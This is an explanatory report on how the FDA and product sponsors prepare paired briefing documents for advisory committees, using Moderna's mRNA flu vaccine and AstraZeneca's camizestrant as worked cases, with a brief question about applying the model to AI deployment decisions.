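# Paired sponsor and agency briefing documents at FDA advisory committees, and whether AI deployment decisions could use them

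## What are the two briefing documents, and why do they exist?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Before some of these decisions, it asks an advisory committee, or panel, of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and advise the agency. Members receive written background before they meet. For a meeting about a particular product, this usually includes two briefing documents, one by the sponsor (the company that wants approval) and one by the FDA's review team (the physicians, statisticians and other scientists who have examined the sponsor's data). Both documents cover the same trials, but their conclusions can differ.

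The FDA's vaccine committee had a pair of briefing documents to read in June 2026, when Moderna wanted approval for mFlusiva, a seasonal flu vaccine based on messenger RNA. Moderna's *mRNA-1010 Influenza Vaccine for Adults ≥50 Years Old* (2026), the sponsor's briefing document, treated everyone aged 50 and over as one group. According to AJMC's *FDA Advisory Committee Supports Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Review* (2026), 2.0% of people who got mFlusiva in a late-stage trial came down with a confirmed flu-like illness, compared with 2.8% of those who got a standard-dose flu shot, for a relative efficacy of 26.6%.

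According to Fierce Biotech, the reviewers found no major deficiencies on effectiveness and agreed that the vaccine had met every success criterion set in advance. But they asked the panel whether a standard-dose shot had been the best comparison, because the preferred vaccines for people 65 and over are high-dose, recombinant, or contain an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response). They also noted that few people in the trial had caught one type of flu, influenza B/Victoria, which left the vaccine's efficacy against it uncertain.

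The FDA's reviewers did not contest the main result, so a panel member gains little here from asking which side has its numbers right. The hard question is what a better result than the standard shot means for a doctor treating a 70-year-old who would otherwise get a stronger one. Readers also interpreted the tone of the FDA's document differently. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, described the agency's scientists as skeptical about the benefits, while an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the agency's view looked "balanced".

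### What the FDA has to find

To request permission to sell a product, a sponsor files an application that includes its trial results. This is a new drug application for a drug, a biologics license application for a vaccine, and a premarket approval application for many devices. A sponsor that wants to sell an existing drug for a new use files a supplement to the original application.

IOM's *Committee Operations*, a chapter from a 1992 Institute of Medicine (IOM) study of FDA panels, describes two findings the FDA must make before approving a drug or biologic. There must be "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled trials, and the benefits must outweigh the risks. (For devices, the law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.) The substantial evidence requirement is largely about method, such as whether the trial had a proper comparison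 group and ran long enough. Weighing benefit against risk takes more judgment. In the flu trial, there were about eight fewer cases of illness for every thousand people vaccinated, and no statistical test can determine how many side effects that benefit would justify.

Robert Temple, who then ran one of the FDA's drug evaluation offices, told the IOM that his staff had usually examined the studies far more closely than a panel could. The agency might therefore already be satisfied that the trials were sound, and still want to know whether the panel found the effect valuable and the side effects acceptable. The voting questions for mFlusiva, in the slides for FDA's *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), were of this kind. Members voted on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, first for adults aged 50 through 64 and then for adults 65 and older. The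 questions split Moderna's single group in two, and the doubt about the comparison applied to the older group.

Many disagreements between sponsors and reviewers concern the endpoint, the outcome a trial counts to judge whether the product works. In Moderna's trial, the endpoint was a flu-like illness that met the trial's definition and that a laboratory test confirmed as influenza. The trial could instead have counted hospital admissions, which matter more to patients but happen less often, so it would have needed far more people. It could also have used antibody levels, which are quick to measure but are only a stand-in for protection against disease, known as a surrogate endpoint. The sponsor also fixes in advance how large a difference will count as success. Moderna's vaccine passed three such tests: it was no worse than the standard shot by more than a set margin, it was better, and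 it was better by more than a set margin.

### Who sits on a panel, and why its vote is only advice

Most members are clinicians and scientists from universities and hospitals. The FDA can also bring in specialists for a single meeting with full voting rights, a practice its centers were adopting when the IOM wrote. Representatives of patients and consumers also attend, but they may not be fully independent of industry. RAPS's *Study*, a news item from a society of regulatory professionals, reported that at some meetings more than half of them had connections to advocacy groups with active industry ties. An industry representative may join the discussion but cannot vote. The sponsor's team and the FDA's reviewers present their cases and answer questions, but they do not vote either.

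All nine voting members backed mFlusiva, the first vaccine the committee had recommended since 2023 (Kim, 2026, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*). The vote did not approve the vaccine, because Congress gave that power to the FDA. The agency's meeting notice, *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (FDA, 2026), describes the committee's function as providing "advice and recommendations".

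In 1992 the IOM held strongly that advisory panels were aids to the FDA's own review. If they were "adjudicatory bodies hearing the presentations of two contending parties", it reasoned, they would need strict rules about private contact with the agency, and there would be a case for letting them set their own agendas. Because they were aids to review, the FDA could write the questions and its staff could talk to members about preliminary matters before a meeting, while agency policy discouraged sponsors from approaching members except through the FDA. The two briefing documents are therefore less evenly matched than opposing legal briefs, because FDA staff write one of them and the FDA also frames the questions and makes the decision.

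### How the documents became public

By 1992, long before the public could read such papers, panel members were receiving the sponsor's data and analyses along with the agency's reviews, often too late to study them properly. Some members complained that sponsors' material was hard to follow, and occasionally one asked the FDA to repackage it. The agency was reluctant because critics could accuse it of using the repackaging to sway the panel. The IOM proposed instead that the sponsor and the agency each write a summary of 20 to 25 pages, in comparable formats. This proposal, which is close to the modern pair of documents, had two modest aims: to give members readable papers and to protect the FDA from blame for how the sponsor's case came across. It did not include publishing the summaries. The agency regarded its staff's analyses as exempt from disclosure and saw no duty to show them even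 to the sponsor before a meeting.

The pressure to publish came from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a general law on government committees. Congress passed it in 1972, when federal agencies were taking advice from a great many outside groups. Legislators valued the expertise but, according to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, feared that industry and other special interests dominated many of the committees and used them to advance their own agendas. The act required, among other things, balanced membership, open meetings and open records. Under Section 10(b), reports, working papers, drafts, studies and any other documents "made available to or prepared for or by" a committee must be open to public inspection, except for material that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts, such as trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

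The section sets no deadline for releasing documents. In February 1991 a reporter for the trade newsletter Food Chemical News asked for two draft reports that a committee on the FDA's operations was about to discuss. The committee's director refused and referred all such requests to the department's FOIA office, and the newsletter sued. In *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Edwards (1992) wrote for the appeals court that nobody should have to file a FOIA request for papers that are not exempt, and that agencies must release them, "whenever practicable", before or on the day of the meeting. He reasoned that an open meeting is of no use to people who cannot follow the committee's discussion.

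Drug panels were a harder case because an FDA regulation barred the agency from disclosing data in a pending application before approval, though the Commissioner could choose to release a summary of selected portions for an open panel meeting. In January 1999 the Health Research Group of Public Citizen, a consumer organization, sued the FDA under FACA and FOIA. The drug company G. D. Searle and the industry's trade association later joined the case on the FDA's side.

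Sources differ on when the suit was settled. Public Citizen's *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web* (2001) dates the settlement to January 2000. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's docket for *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1999), however, the parties settled the FACA claim in two stages, in July and September 1999, and the judge's January 2000 opinion dealt with the separate FOIA claims. The docket is the better authority on dates. Because the parties settled the FACA claim, no judge ruled in this case on whether FACA overrode the FDA's confidentiality rule. The agency resolved that question by agreement and then by announcing its own interpretation.

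FDA made that announcement in November 1999, in *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999). The agency adopted the appeals court's formula and committed to using the Commissioner's discretion in line with it. For open meetings of its drug panels from January 1, 2000, it would release what members received before or at the meeting, whenever practicable and subject to the FOIA exemptions. Under a draft issued the next month, FDA's *Disclosing Information Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999), the agency would make the pair visible by posting the sponsor's package and its own together 24 hours before the meeting.

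Public access may have led the FDA to give its panels less data. That October, an FDA official said the agency would ask its panels narrower questions to limit how much application data they received, according to a notice listed with Pink Sheet's *Public Citizen/FDA Settlement Will Speed Access To Advisory Committee Info*. If the FDA did this, the public gained access to a smaller file than panels had received before.

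The next dispute was over when the public would get the papers. An FDA regulation dating from 1979 promised that the public would receive a committee's papers at the same time as its members, and Public Citizen believed that the agency had never complied. In January 2001 the FDA moved to drop the promise. It argued in *Public Hearing Before a Public Advisory Committee* (2001) that FACA did not require simultaneous release and that the practice would harm the panels' work, because members would have to wait for their papers while staff blacked out trade secrets. Public Citizen objected, and the agency withdrew the fast-track version of the change that April, but it kept following the new policy, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee documents*. The regulation still contained the promise in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal rules.

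In August 2008 the FDA replaced its separate draft guidances for drugs, biologics and devices with one guidance for all its open advisory committee meetings, FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008). The agency would now post its own briefing document and the sponsor's together at least two full business days before the meeting, at the end of a 55-business-day preparation timetable.

### Did the FDA intend the documents to oppose each other?

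The FDA did not argue, in either its December 1999 draft guidance or its 2008 guidance, that a panel judges better with two opposed accounts in front of it. In the draft, it described its aim as making compliance with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) "as efficient as possible". In 2008 it named public access under the same act as an important goal, along with saving time and effort in preparing the documents. It also did not require a pair, since the 2008 definition covers material prepared by the agency "and/or" the sponsor. FACA does require balance, but only in a committee's membership, not in what the members read. The FDA promised to post a notice with each sponsor's document that the statements are the sponsor's and that the agency "does not necessarily agree" with them, but it explained the notice as a way to avoid seeming to endorse them.

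Others came closer to an adversarial argument. Some FDA officials told the IOM that sponsors always present their best case, so the agency had a duty to expose the weak points and could not be neutral. The IOM was more cautious and asked for reviews that were critical but fair. Public Citizen mainly wanted the agency's document. Its *Comments on FDA Proposed Changes to Disclosure of Information* accused companies of manipulating information about new drugs and called the FDA's reviews "the only reliable source of objective information" about them. This argument supports publishing the reviews whether or not sponsors write anything.

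There are two briefing documents because FDA scientists must assess an application whether or not a panel meets, and the sponsor will want to argue its own case. Disclosure law made public what each sends to the panel. The FDA therefore makes no promise that two documents inform readers better than one would, and any evidence of that benefit has to come from how panels use them.

AI developers face a similar decision when they consider releasing a model. They decide whether to deploy it and also produce much of the evidence about its safety. Would these decisions go better if an evaluator outside the company wrote its own account of the same evidence for the same readers? The FDA has published paired sponsor and agency briefing documents for a quarter of a century, and their record is a reasonable place to start looking for an answer.

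## Who writes what, who sees what, and when?

In its 2008 guidance, the FDA scheduled the preparation of both briefing documents in business days before the panel's meeting. The guidance doesn't bind the sponsor or the agency, but the FDA still includes it in its list of *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*. The dates in the table show when each step would have fallen for the June 18, 2026 meeting on Moderna's flu vaccine.

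| Business days before | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | April 1 | The FDA tells the sponsor that a panel will discuss its product |
| 42 | April 20 | A sponsor that claims trade secrets submits a complete version and a redacted one |
| 22 | May 18 | Every sponsor submits its final document |
| 21 to 14 | May 19 to 29 | The FDA sends both documents to the panel, and its own to the sponsor |
| 13 to 9 | June 1 to 5 | The sponsor may object to the release of confidential information in the FDA's document |
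| 7 | June 9 | The FDA sends the public versions of both documents for posting |
| 2 | June 16 | Last day for the FDA to post both documents |

In its day-55 notice, the FDA explains what the meeting will focus on and may suggest what the sponsor's document should include. A sponsor willing to publish its whole document then has 33 business days to write it. A sponsor that wants to withhold trade secrets has only 13, because the FDA needs time to check the proposed redactions. The agency openly uses the later deadline to encourage documents it can publish in full. The cover of Moderna's document carried the label for these, "available for public release". If a sponsor misses its deadline, the FDA does not intend to give the panel the sponsor's document before the meeting.

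The FDA's reviewers are still working on their own document when they receive the sponsor's, so they can answer the sponsor's arguments in it. If the sponsor claims that its document contains secrets, the reviewers get the complete text on day 41, at least four weeks before anything goes to the panel. The sponsor sees the agency's document only after finalizing its own.

The sponsor also has little chance to respond in writing. Between days 13 and 9 it may object to the release of its confidential information, but the guidance gives it no right to correct a number or change an interpretation. By then the panel should already have the agency's text. Either document can still be corrected through addenda and errata, which are part of the standard process for cancer drug panels, according to FDA's draft guidance *Combined FDA and Sponsor Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing Document*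 (2024).

Makers of medical devices get a better chance to comment. They and the FDA's device center exchange drafts and comment on each other's before the panel sees either one, according to Gede, in *To Join Or Not To Join*. (Gede is an executive at 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for panel meetings.)

Panel members have the papers for at least two weeks, but the public may have them for only two days. Alvarado reported that the FDA posted the documents on Moderna's vaccine on a Tuesday for a Thursday meeting. In *Optimizing the Food and Drug Administration's Use of and Processes for Advisory Committees*, comments for Public Citizen, Steinbrook (2024) says this is a problem for outsiders who want to speak at the meeting. The documents can run to hundreds of pages, and speakers often have to submit their slides on the day the documents appear. Steinbrook asked the FDA to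 post them five to seven business days before the meeting. The agency's timetable allows this, since staff should have finished the public versions by day 7.

### What the review team works from

The review team has far more evidence than either document contains. According to Bugin's *What does FDA do during review?*, a presentation from the FDA's Office of New Drugs, reviewers examine the raw data as well as the sponsor's summaries. They recreate the sponsor's analyses, run new ones where necessary, and look for weaknesses in the trials' design. A typical team includes a physician, a statistician, pharmacologists, a toxicologist and chemists, along with specialists who review inspections of the trial sites.

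Raw data here means records on individual patients. The 2008 guidance defines it as a complete set of case report forms (on which trial staff record each participant's results), tabulations of those forms, or line-by-line listings.

*Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an older page from a handbook of the FDA's drug center, gives two examples of what reviewers do with such data. A medical reviewer may check how well a drug worked in a group of patients that the sponsor did not analyze separately. The reviewer may also disagree with the sponsor about which patients belong in the analysis, and retest the claim of effectiveness on a different set. The two briefing documents can therefore give different results for the same trial even if neither side made an arithmetic mistake.

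The team also has a record of earlier exchanges between the agency and the sponsor. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out rules for these exchanges. It is a letter of commitments that accompanies the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which drug companies pay fees toward the cost of review. Before a sponsor applies to sell a new drug or biologic, it can meet the review team to agree on what a complete application will contain, and the FDA records the agreement in its minutes. Earlier still, a sponsor can ask whether a planned trial's design is adequate. The FDA answers in writing within 45 days and explains any disagreement. If the two sides later dispute an endpoint in front of a panel, the agency may be able to cite a warning it gave before the trial began.

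Panel members cannot repeat the reviewers' work. The FDA generally treats raw clinical data as exempt from disclosure, and members may not discuss exempt material in open session even if they have received it. A member who finds different results in the two documents can ask each side how it reached its figure, but has no practical way to recalculate either one.

### Redaction and promotional claims

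Under the guidance, the FDA normally publishes summaries of safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols and statistical analyses, unless the sponsor shows that releasing them would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The FDA normally withholds manufacturing processes, supplier names, production costs and raw data. This protects most of a company's commercial secrets while giving the public enough information to follow an argument about whether the product works.

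A sponsor that wants more redactions must explain each one in detail, and the FDA decides. If the FDA refuses, the sponsor can accept the decision, remove the disputed information from its own document, or go to court. If it goes to court, the FDA withholds the disputed information and may postpone the meeting. Removing the information also keeps it from panel members, who would otherwise have received the complete text. The sponsor cannot remove anything from the agency's document and can only argue its case to the FDA or sue.

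The FDA's guidance also advises sponsors against misleading or promotional statements, including those that go beyond a study's conclusions or speculate about clinical or commercial benefits that the data do not support. It discourages defamatory, irrelevant and intemperate language too. These recommendations are not binding, but the FDA can post a correction on its website if a sponsor's document contains promotional or misleading statements. The guidance offers sponsors no similar way to correct the agency's document.

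The FDA posts a notice with each sponsor's document in which it distances itself from the sponsor's statements and says that it has not made a final determination. This matters to anyone who reads the pair as a preview of the decision, because the FDA has not yet made its decision when the documents appear, even if its reviewers have written a critical assessment.

### Why sponsors learn the FDA's concerns late

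Sponsors complain that they have to write their documents before they know what the FDA will object to. According to Gede, a drug company typically learns which issues the panel will discuss only when the agency's document arrives, 20 calendar days before the meeting. For the June 2026 meeting, that would have been May 29, which was the last day of the FDA's window for sending it and 11 days after Moderna's document was due.

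The FDA gives sponsors some earlier warning. In a standard review of a new drug, which takes about a year, the review team meets internally around month five. According to the commitment letter, staff will generally call the sponsor within two weeks of that meeting to describe any significant issues found so far. Gede argues that these calls are usually vague because the review is still under way and the topics for a panel are still changing.

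The sponsor gets a fuller account before its late-cycle meeting with the FDA, which takes place at least 12 calendar days before the panel meets. At least 10 days before the late-cycle meeting, the FDA sends the sponsor a memo on the main problems, possible questions for the panel, and its briefing document if it has not already sent it. The sponsor should therefore have all of this at least 22 days before the panel meets. For an expedited review, the FDA can send these documents as late as two days before the late-cycle meeting, which cuts the guaranteed notice to 14 days.

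According to Gede, this uncertainty is why sponsors' documents are often longer than the agency's. A company that does not know which weakness the reviewers will pick out has to cover all of them. It also cannot save a new result for the panel, because the FDA must already have all the data in its document. If it responds to a late concern with a major new analysis, the agency may extend its decision deadline by three months. Gede's firm is paid to prepare sponsors, so it has an interest in describing the process as hard on them, but the FDA's own deadlines support the complaint about timing.

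The FDA's reason for not starting earlier is that a document either side prepares too far ahead may miss the issues the panel will discuss, because nobody has fully identified them yet. The review schedule also limits the time for preparation. The FDA plans to complete its primary and secondary reviews before the late-cycle meeting, and the panel has to meet at least two months before the agency's deadline for a decision, or six weeks before it in a priority review.

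This explains why both documents come late in the review. The sponsor has to finish first partly because staff must check its document for completeness and private information before posting the two together. The order also helps readers. The FDA notes in its draft guidance on combined documents, which follow a different timetable, that writing second lets it respond directly to the sponsor's views. This is also true of separate documents, although the sponsor's document cannot contain a reply.

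In December 2020, during negotiations over the current commitments, companies asked for a guidance document and a public workshop on improving the panel process (Oakes, 2021, *PDUFA VII negotiations continue as industry presses for clear timelines*). The FDA replied that it was working on its internal preparation for meetings, but that this would not affect industry's role in them.

The current commitments run until September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposed replacement, describes small additions to some provisions. For example, the FDA would give more explanation when it requests information after a late-cycle meeting. This would help sponsors understand late requests, but they would not learn the FDA's objections any sooner.

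### The voting question and the running order

The FDA writes the voting question and can keep revising it after both documents are finished. The sponsor sees possible questions in the late-cycle package and can discuss the underlying issues at the late-cycle meeting. But the FDA promises the final wording to the sponsor and the panel only two calendar days before the panel meets. The wording may affect how members vote, and it determines which parts of a document turn out to matter. For example, a sponsor that has argued for a single group of patients may find that the panel will vote on two.

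On the day, the sponsor finally gets to answer the agency's document, but in most of the formal presentations it still speaks first. FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) April 30, 2026 Agenda* (2026) shows the running order for AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant:

- 8:00: introductions and a statement on conflicts of interest
- 8:10: opening remarks by the FDA
- 8:25: public hearing
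- 8:55: AstraZeneca's presentation
- 9:40: the FDA's presentation
- 10:25: break
- 10:35: clarifying questions
- 11:00: the panel's discussion of the FDA's questions
- 12:00: lunch

The FDA had 15 minutes at the start to frame the issues. AstraZeneca then had 45 minutes for its main presentation, followed by 45 minutes for the FDA's. AstraZeneca used part of its time to bring in cancer specialists from two university hospitals, who spoke about the disease and the drug's place in treatment. The FDA's main speaker was one of its own clinical reviewers. The agenda left 25 minutes for clarifying questions, when panel members could question either side about points in the documents, and an hour for the panel's own discussion. The panel considered a second AstraZeneca drug that afternoon on the same schedule.

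Other panels arrange the day differently. At the vaccine meeting in June, an outside scientist spoke about existing flu vaccines before Moderna presented, and the company's hour included time for questions, according to FDA's *193rd Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2026). The FDA's slides show that the public hearing came after lunch, so members of the public could respond to what they had heard that morning. At the cancer meeting, they had to speak before either side had presented its case in full. The vaccine panel also had an hour to ask all the presenters further questions before its hour of discussion and voting.

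The panel may not share FDA reviewers' doubts, even though the agency controls the process. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that the vaccine panel unanimously supported Moderna, though many had expected less support because of the agency's criticisms.

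## How does a disagreement between sponsor and agency reach the panel?

On April 28, 2026, two days before its cancer panel discussed AstraZeneca's drug camizestrant, the FDA posted a combined briefing document (FDA, 2026). The agency uses this format, which has its own rules, for cancer drugs. AstraZeneca and the FDA's reviewers each wrote their own position, and the two appear in turn under most headings, so a reader can see exactly where they disagreed. Four of their disputes were of different kinds and had very different outcomes at the meeting.

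### The SERENA-6 trial

Camizestrant is a pill for a common type of advanced breast cancer that grows in response to estrogen. Doctors can hold this cancer back but cannot cure it. Patients usually start on an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers estrogen levels, and a CDK4/6 inhibitor, which blocks proteins that cancer cells need to divide. They take both until the cancer progresses, which usually means a scan shows growth or spread, and then change treatment.

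By that point, about 40% of patients have tumors with a mutation in ESR1, the gene for the estrogen receptor. The mutated receptor can stay active without estrogen, so lowering estrogen works less well. A blood test can detect the mutation in fragments of tumor DNA before a scan shows any change. AstraZeneca proposed that when the test finds the mutation, doctors replace the aromatase inhibitor with camizestrant, which blocks the receptor itself, and keep the CDK4/6 inhibitor.

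The SERENA-6 trial tested this idea. Investigators screened 3,325 patients with blood tests every two to three months. They found the mutation in 548 and randomly assigned 315 whose cancer had not progressed. Of these, 157 switched to camizestrant and 158 stayed on the aromatase inhibitor. Both groups took placebos so neither patients nor doctors knew who had switched.

The main endpoint was progression-free survival, the time from random assignment until the cancer progressed on a scan or the patient died. AstraZeneca also measured overall survival and the time until a second progression, on whatever treatment came next.

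| Outcome | Median with camizestrant | Median with aromatase inhibitor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression-free survival | 16.0 months | 9.2 months | 0.44 |
| Time to second progression or death | 25.7 months | 19.1 months | 0.63 |
| Overall survival | Too early to say | Too early to say | 0.87 |

A hazard ratio of 0.44 means that, at any given time, patients in the camizestrant group were progressing or dying at 44% of the rate in the other group. For overall survival, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.30, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or some harm. Only 95 patients had died, and the final analysis needs 165 deaths, which AstraZeneca expects in about 2028. Even then, if the drug reduces the death rate by 30%, the trial has only a 63% chance of detecting the effect.

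### How much does camizestrant lengthen the QT interval?

AstraZeneca and the FDA agreed that camizestrant slows the heart, by a median of 14 beats a minute in the SERENA-6 trial. They disagreed about whether it also lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to fire and reset, as measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A long QT interval can lead to torsades de pointes, a fast, abnormal rhythm that can be fatal.

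The QT interval also gets longer whenever the heart slows down, with or without a drug, so researchers correct each reading for heart rate. Fridericia's formula, a standard correction, divides the interval by the cube root of the time between beats in seconds. If a patient's heart slows from 73 beats a minute to 59, the slower rate accounts for an increase from 400 to about 429 milliseconds under this formula, and researchers attribute only the excess to the drug. Alternatively, they can calculate a separate correction for each patient from that patient's own readings.

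AstraZeneca tried both methods on data from SERENA-1, an earlier phase 1 trial. At the proposed dose, the estimated increase was 3.0 milliseconds with the individual correction and 16 with Fridericia's. The company relied on the individual correction. It reported that the upper end of the confidence interval was below 10 milliseconds, and concluded from this that the drug had no clinically relevant effect. With Fridericia's formula, the estimate itself is above 10, so whether the drug passes this test depends on which correction is used.

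AstraZeneca gave neither estimate in its discussion of the QT interval. The FDA gave both in its reply, and argued that the individual correction may underestimate the effect of a drug that slows the heart this much. It concluded that the data were insufficient and did not adopt 16 milliseconds as the right answer.

The two sides repeated the argument at the meeting, according to FDA's transcript, *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting* (2026). Andrew Walding, AstraZeneca's head of safety for the drug, defended the study by citing its 24-hour recordings, its 80,000 data points per patient and a methods paper that FDA staff had helped write. Joshua Donaldson, an FDA reviewer, answered that a clinically significant effect could not be excluded. Neither man mentioned the two estimates in his presentation, so members who had read the briefing document were better placed to understand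 why two teams of experts disagreed about the same ECGs.

### What caused one patient's arrhythmia?

One patient in SERENA-1 did develop torsades de pointes. She was 56 and was taking camizestrant with ribociclib, a CDK4/6 inhibitor that doctors already knew could lengthen the QT interval. Within about a week of starting the combination, her heart rate fell from 87 to 55 beats a minute and her corrected QT interval rose from 435 to 561 milliseconds. She kept taking both drugs and fainted about a week later. After she reached the hospital, her heart went into ventricular fibrillation, in which it quivers instead of pumping. Staff shocked it back into rhythm, and she recovered.

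AstraZeneca attributed the event to ribociclib. It pointed out that the drug's label requires doctors to act on a QT reading that high, and her doctors had not. It listed other possible contributors, including vomiting and diarrhea, abnormal electrolyte levels, anti-nausea drugs that can also lengthen the QT interval, and a history of cardiovascular problems.

The FDA's reviewers examined her ECGs and judged the event drug related. They argued that the combination was dangerous because ribociclib roughly doubles the amount of camizestrant in the body, and because the slow heartbeat that camizestrant causes makes a long QT interval more likely to trigger an arrhythmia.

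A case history in the appendix makes some of AstraZeneca's explanations less convincing. The reading of 561 milliseconds came from a central laboratory, while the local reading that day was 455, which may be why nobody stopped the drugs. The patient's potassium and magnesium were normal that day, and the low potassium result came later, in the hospital. Her recorded history included abnormal blood fats but no heart disease. But the vomiting and the anti-nausea drugs did come before the high reading.

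None of this identifies the cause. Her QT interval grew by 126 milliseconds, whereas ribociclib lengthens it by about 20 on average and the higher estimate for camizestrant is 16. Data from more patients on the same combination would help, but only 23 people in SERENA-6 took it, and AstraZeneca counted 83 across its trials.

The FDA's account of the case varied. One passage of the briefing document called it fatal, but FDA (2026) listed that sentence in an errata sheet. At the meeting, Mirat Shah, who led the clinical review team, was more cautious than the document, acknowledging confounding factors and saying that the agency could not exclude a contribution from the two drugs. Donaldson was firmer later that morning, telling members that the case reflected "the real risk" of the combination.

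### What had the FDA told AstraZeneca?

AstraZeneca's history of the application starts in February 2021, before the trial began. According to the company, the FDA "generally agreed" with its proposals for the patients, design, endpoints and statistics. Directly below, the FDA gave its own account of the exchange. It had told AstraZeneca to justify both testing for the mutation and switching patients whose cancer had not progressed, and said those patients must at least be told that they might be giving up a treatment that was still working.

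The FDA also listed an exchange from November 2024, when it said that time to second progression would not be acceptable evidence of efficacy in this trial, and one from April 2025, when it said that AstraZeneca could submit its application but that whether the results supported approval was still an open question. It also played down the "breakthrough therapy" status it had granted the drug in May 2025. That status rests on preliminary evidence and is not a finding that the benefits outweigh the risks.

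The two versions are mostly compatible. The FDA acknowledged that it had not objected to progression-free survival as the main endpoint. A company can have the agency's agreement on how to run a trial and still not know whether a good result will be enough. AstraZeneca emphasized the agreement and the FDA emphasized the conditions. Neither reproduced the original correspondence in the document, so members could not check whether either emphasis was fair.

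At the meeting, AstraZeneca's Ingrid Mayer said that the company had "aligned with the FDA" on the design in 2021 and followed its advice throughout. Donaldson then went through the exchanges again, giving a different account, and added that they had taken place only in writing. AstraZeneca had canceled the teleconference attached to each of the three requests after the FDA sent written comments.

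The FDA's record dates its warning about second progression to November 2024 in two places and to February 2021 in another. The difference matters because investigators assigned the last patient in September 2024, so only the earlier warning could have changed the trial's design. The FDA did not resolve the conflict in its errata sheet. It did soften another passage there, changing a statement that it had "cautioned" AstraZeneca about the switching strategy to say that it had "requested" a rationale.

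### Is an earlier switch a better one?

Everyone accepted that progression-free survival was 16.0 months in one group and 9.2 months in the other, but they disagreed about whether this meant that patients were better off.

The FDA's objection was to the comparison. Under standard care, a patient whose cancer progresses moves on to a new drug. SERENA-6 compared starting a new drug early with not having started one yet, and AstraZeneca did not let patients in the control group take camizestrant when their cancer progressed. Suppose that a patient stays on the aromatase inhibitor for 9.2 months, and that camizestrant then controls her cancer for another 6.8. She has had 16 months of control, the same as a patient who switched at once, but in SERENA-6 she would have counted as progressing at 9.2 months. If camizestrant works for less than 6.8 months after progression, she would have done better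 to switch early. If it works for longer, she would have done better to wait. (Medians from a trial do not add up this neatly, but the problem is the same.)

AstraZeneca argued that drugs of this kind work poorly in patients whose cancer has already progressed, because the tumor has by then acquired other mutations and depends less on estrogen. Two similar drugs, elacestrant and imlunestrant, held the cancer back for a median of just under four months in such patients. The company also cited PADA-1, an academic trial that tested an early switch to an older drug, fulvestrant. In the control group, 47 patients took fulvestrant after their cancer progressed, and it held the cancer back for a median of only 3.5 months.

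The FDA replied that patients in the elacestrant and imlunestrant trials had taken those drugs alone, without a CDK4/6 inhibitor, and may have differed from those in SERENA-6 in other ways. The 47 patients from PADA-1 were only 54% of its control group and might not have been typical. The agency pointed instead to a result that covered everyone in PADA-1, the time until patients stopped both the hormone treatment and the CDK4/6 inhibitor, or died. This was 11.9 months with an early switch and 10.6 months without one, and the hazard ratio was 1.02, which is practically no difference. The FDA warned that this result was exploratory too. AstraZeneca had indirect reasons to expect an early switch to be better, but neither side had a trial that could settle the question.

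Time to second progression is of limited help, even though it includes the next treatment, because by then patients in the camizestrant group had received two new treatments and those in the control group only one. Doctors also chose the next treatment themselves, and the two sides described those choices differently. AstraZeneca told the panel that about half of the control patients had received a drug that degrades the estrogen receptor or another newer hormone treatment. Donaldson said that only 13% had received an oral drug of camizestrant's type. The two figures are consistent because, according to a table in the briefing document, most of the patients AstraZeneca counted had received fulvestrant, which is an injection.

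AstraZeneca then conceded the FDA's central point. Cynthia Huang-Bartlett, who led the drug's clinical program, told the panel that SERENA-6 "was not designed to assess" whether switching early was better than using an oral drug of this type at progression. She said the trial tested the simpler question of whether the switch delayed progression. The company and the agency now disagreed about whether that delay was valuable in itself.

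Several speakers in the public hearing thought it was. Sarah Sammons, a breast cancer specialist, said that many of her patients feel worse while their scans remain stable. A nurse read a statement for Deanna Hirsch, a patient whose blood test had found the mutation while her treatment was still working. Hirsch could only wait, and the cancer spread to her liver. Her case shows why patients want the option to switch early, though it cannot show that doing so would have helped her.

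Ming-Hei Tai, a hospital pharmacist, told members that the briefing document had covered the main concerns well. He used his four minutes to argue more broadly that in patients whose cancer has not progressed, a trial has to show both that the old treatment has stopped working and that the new one works. The FDA also worried that if it accepted this design, companies might use it to move more toxic drugs into earlier treatment without showing that patients live longer. The agency suggested a trial in which one group would stay on its first treatment until the cancer progressed and then switch to a treatment chosen in advance, which could be the new drug.

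### The voting question changed

In the briefing document, the FDA proposed asking the panel whether "the benefit-risk assessment" was "favorable" for camizestrant with a CDK4/6 inhibitor. The panel voted on the version in the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2026), which was whether "clinically meaningful benefit for camizestrant" had "been demonstrated". The new wording also specified that treatment would begin before progression on a scan.

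This removed risk from the question. A member who believed the drug clearly helped patients but endangered the heart could have voted no on the draft and would have had to vote yes on the final version. The added phrase also drew attention to the early switch, the FDA's main objection. The agency had not dropped risk from its questions in general, since that afternoon it asked the same panel whether the benefit of another AstraZeneca drug, for prostate cancer, outweighed the risk.

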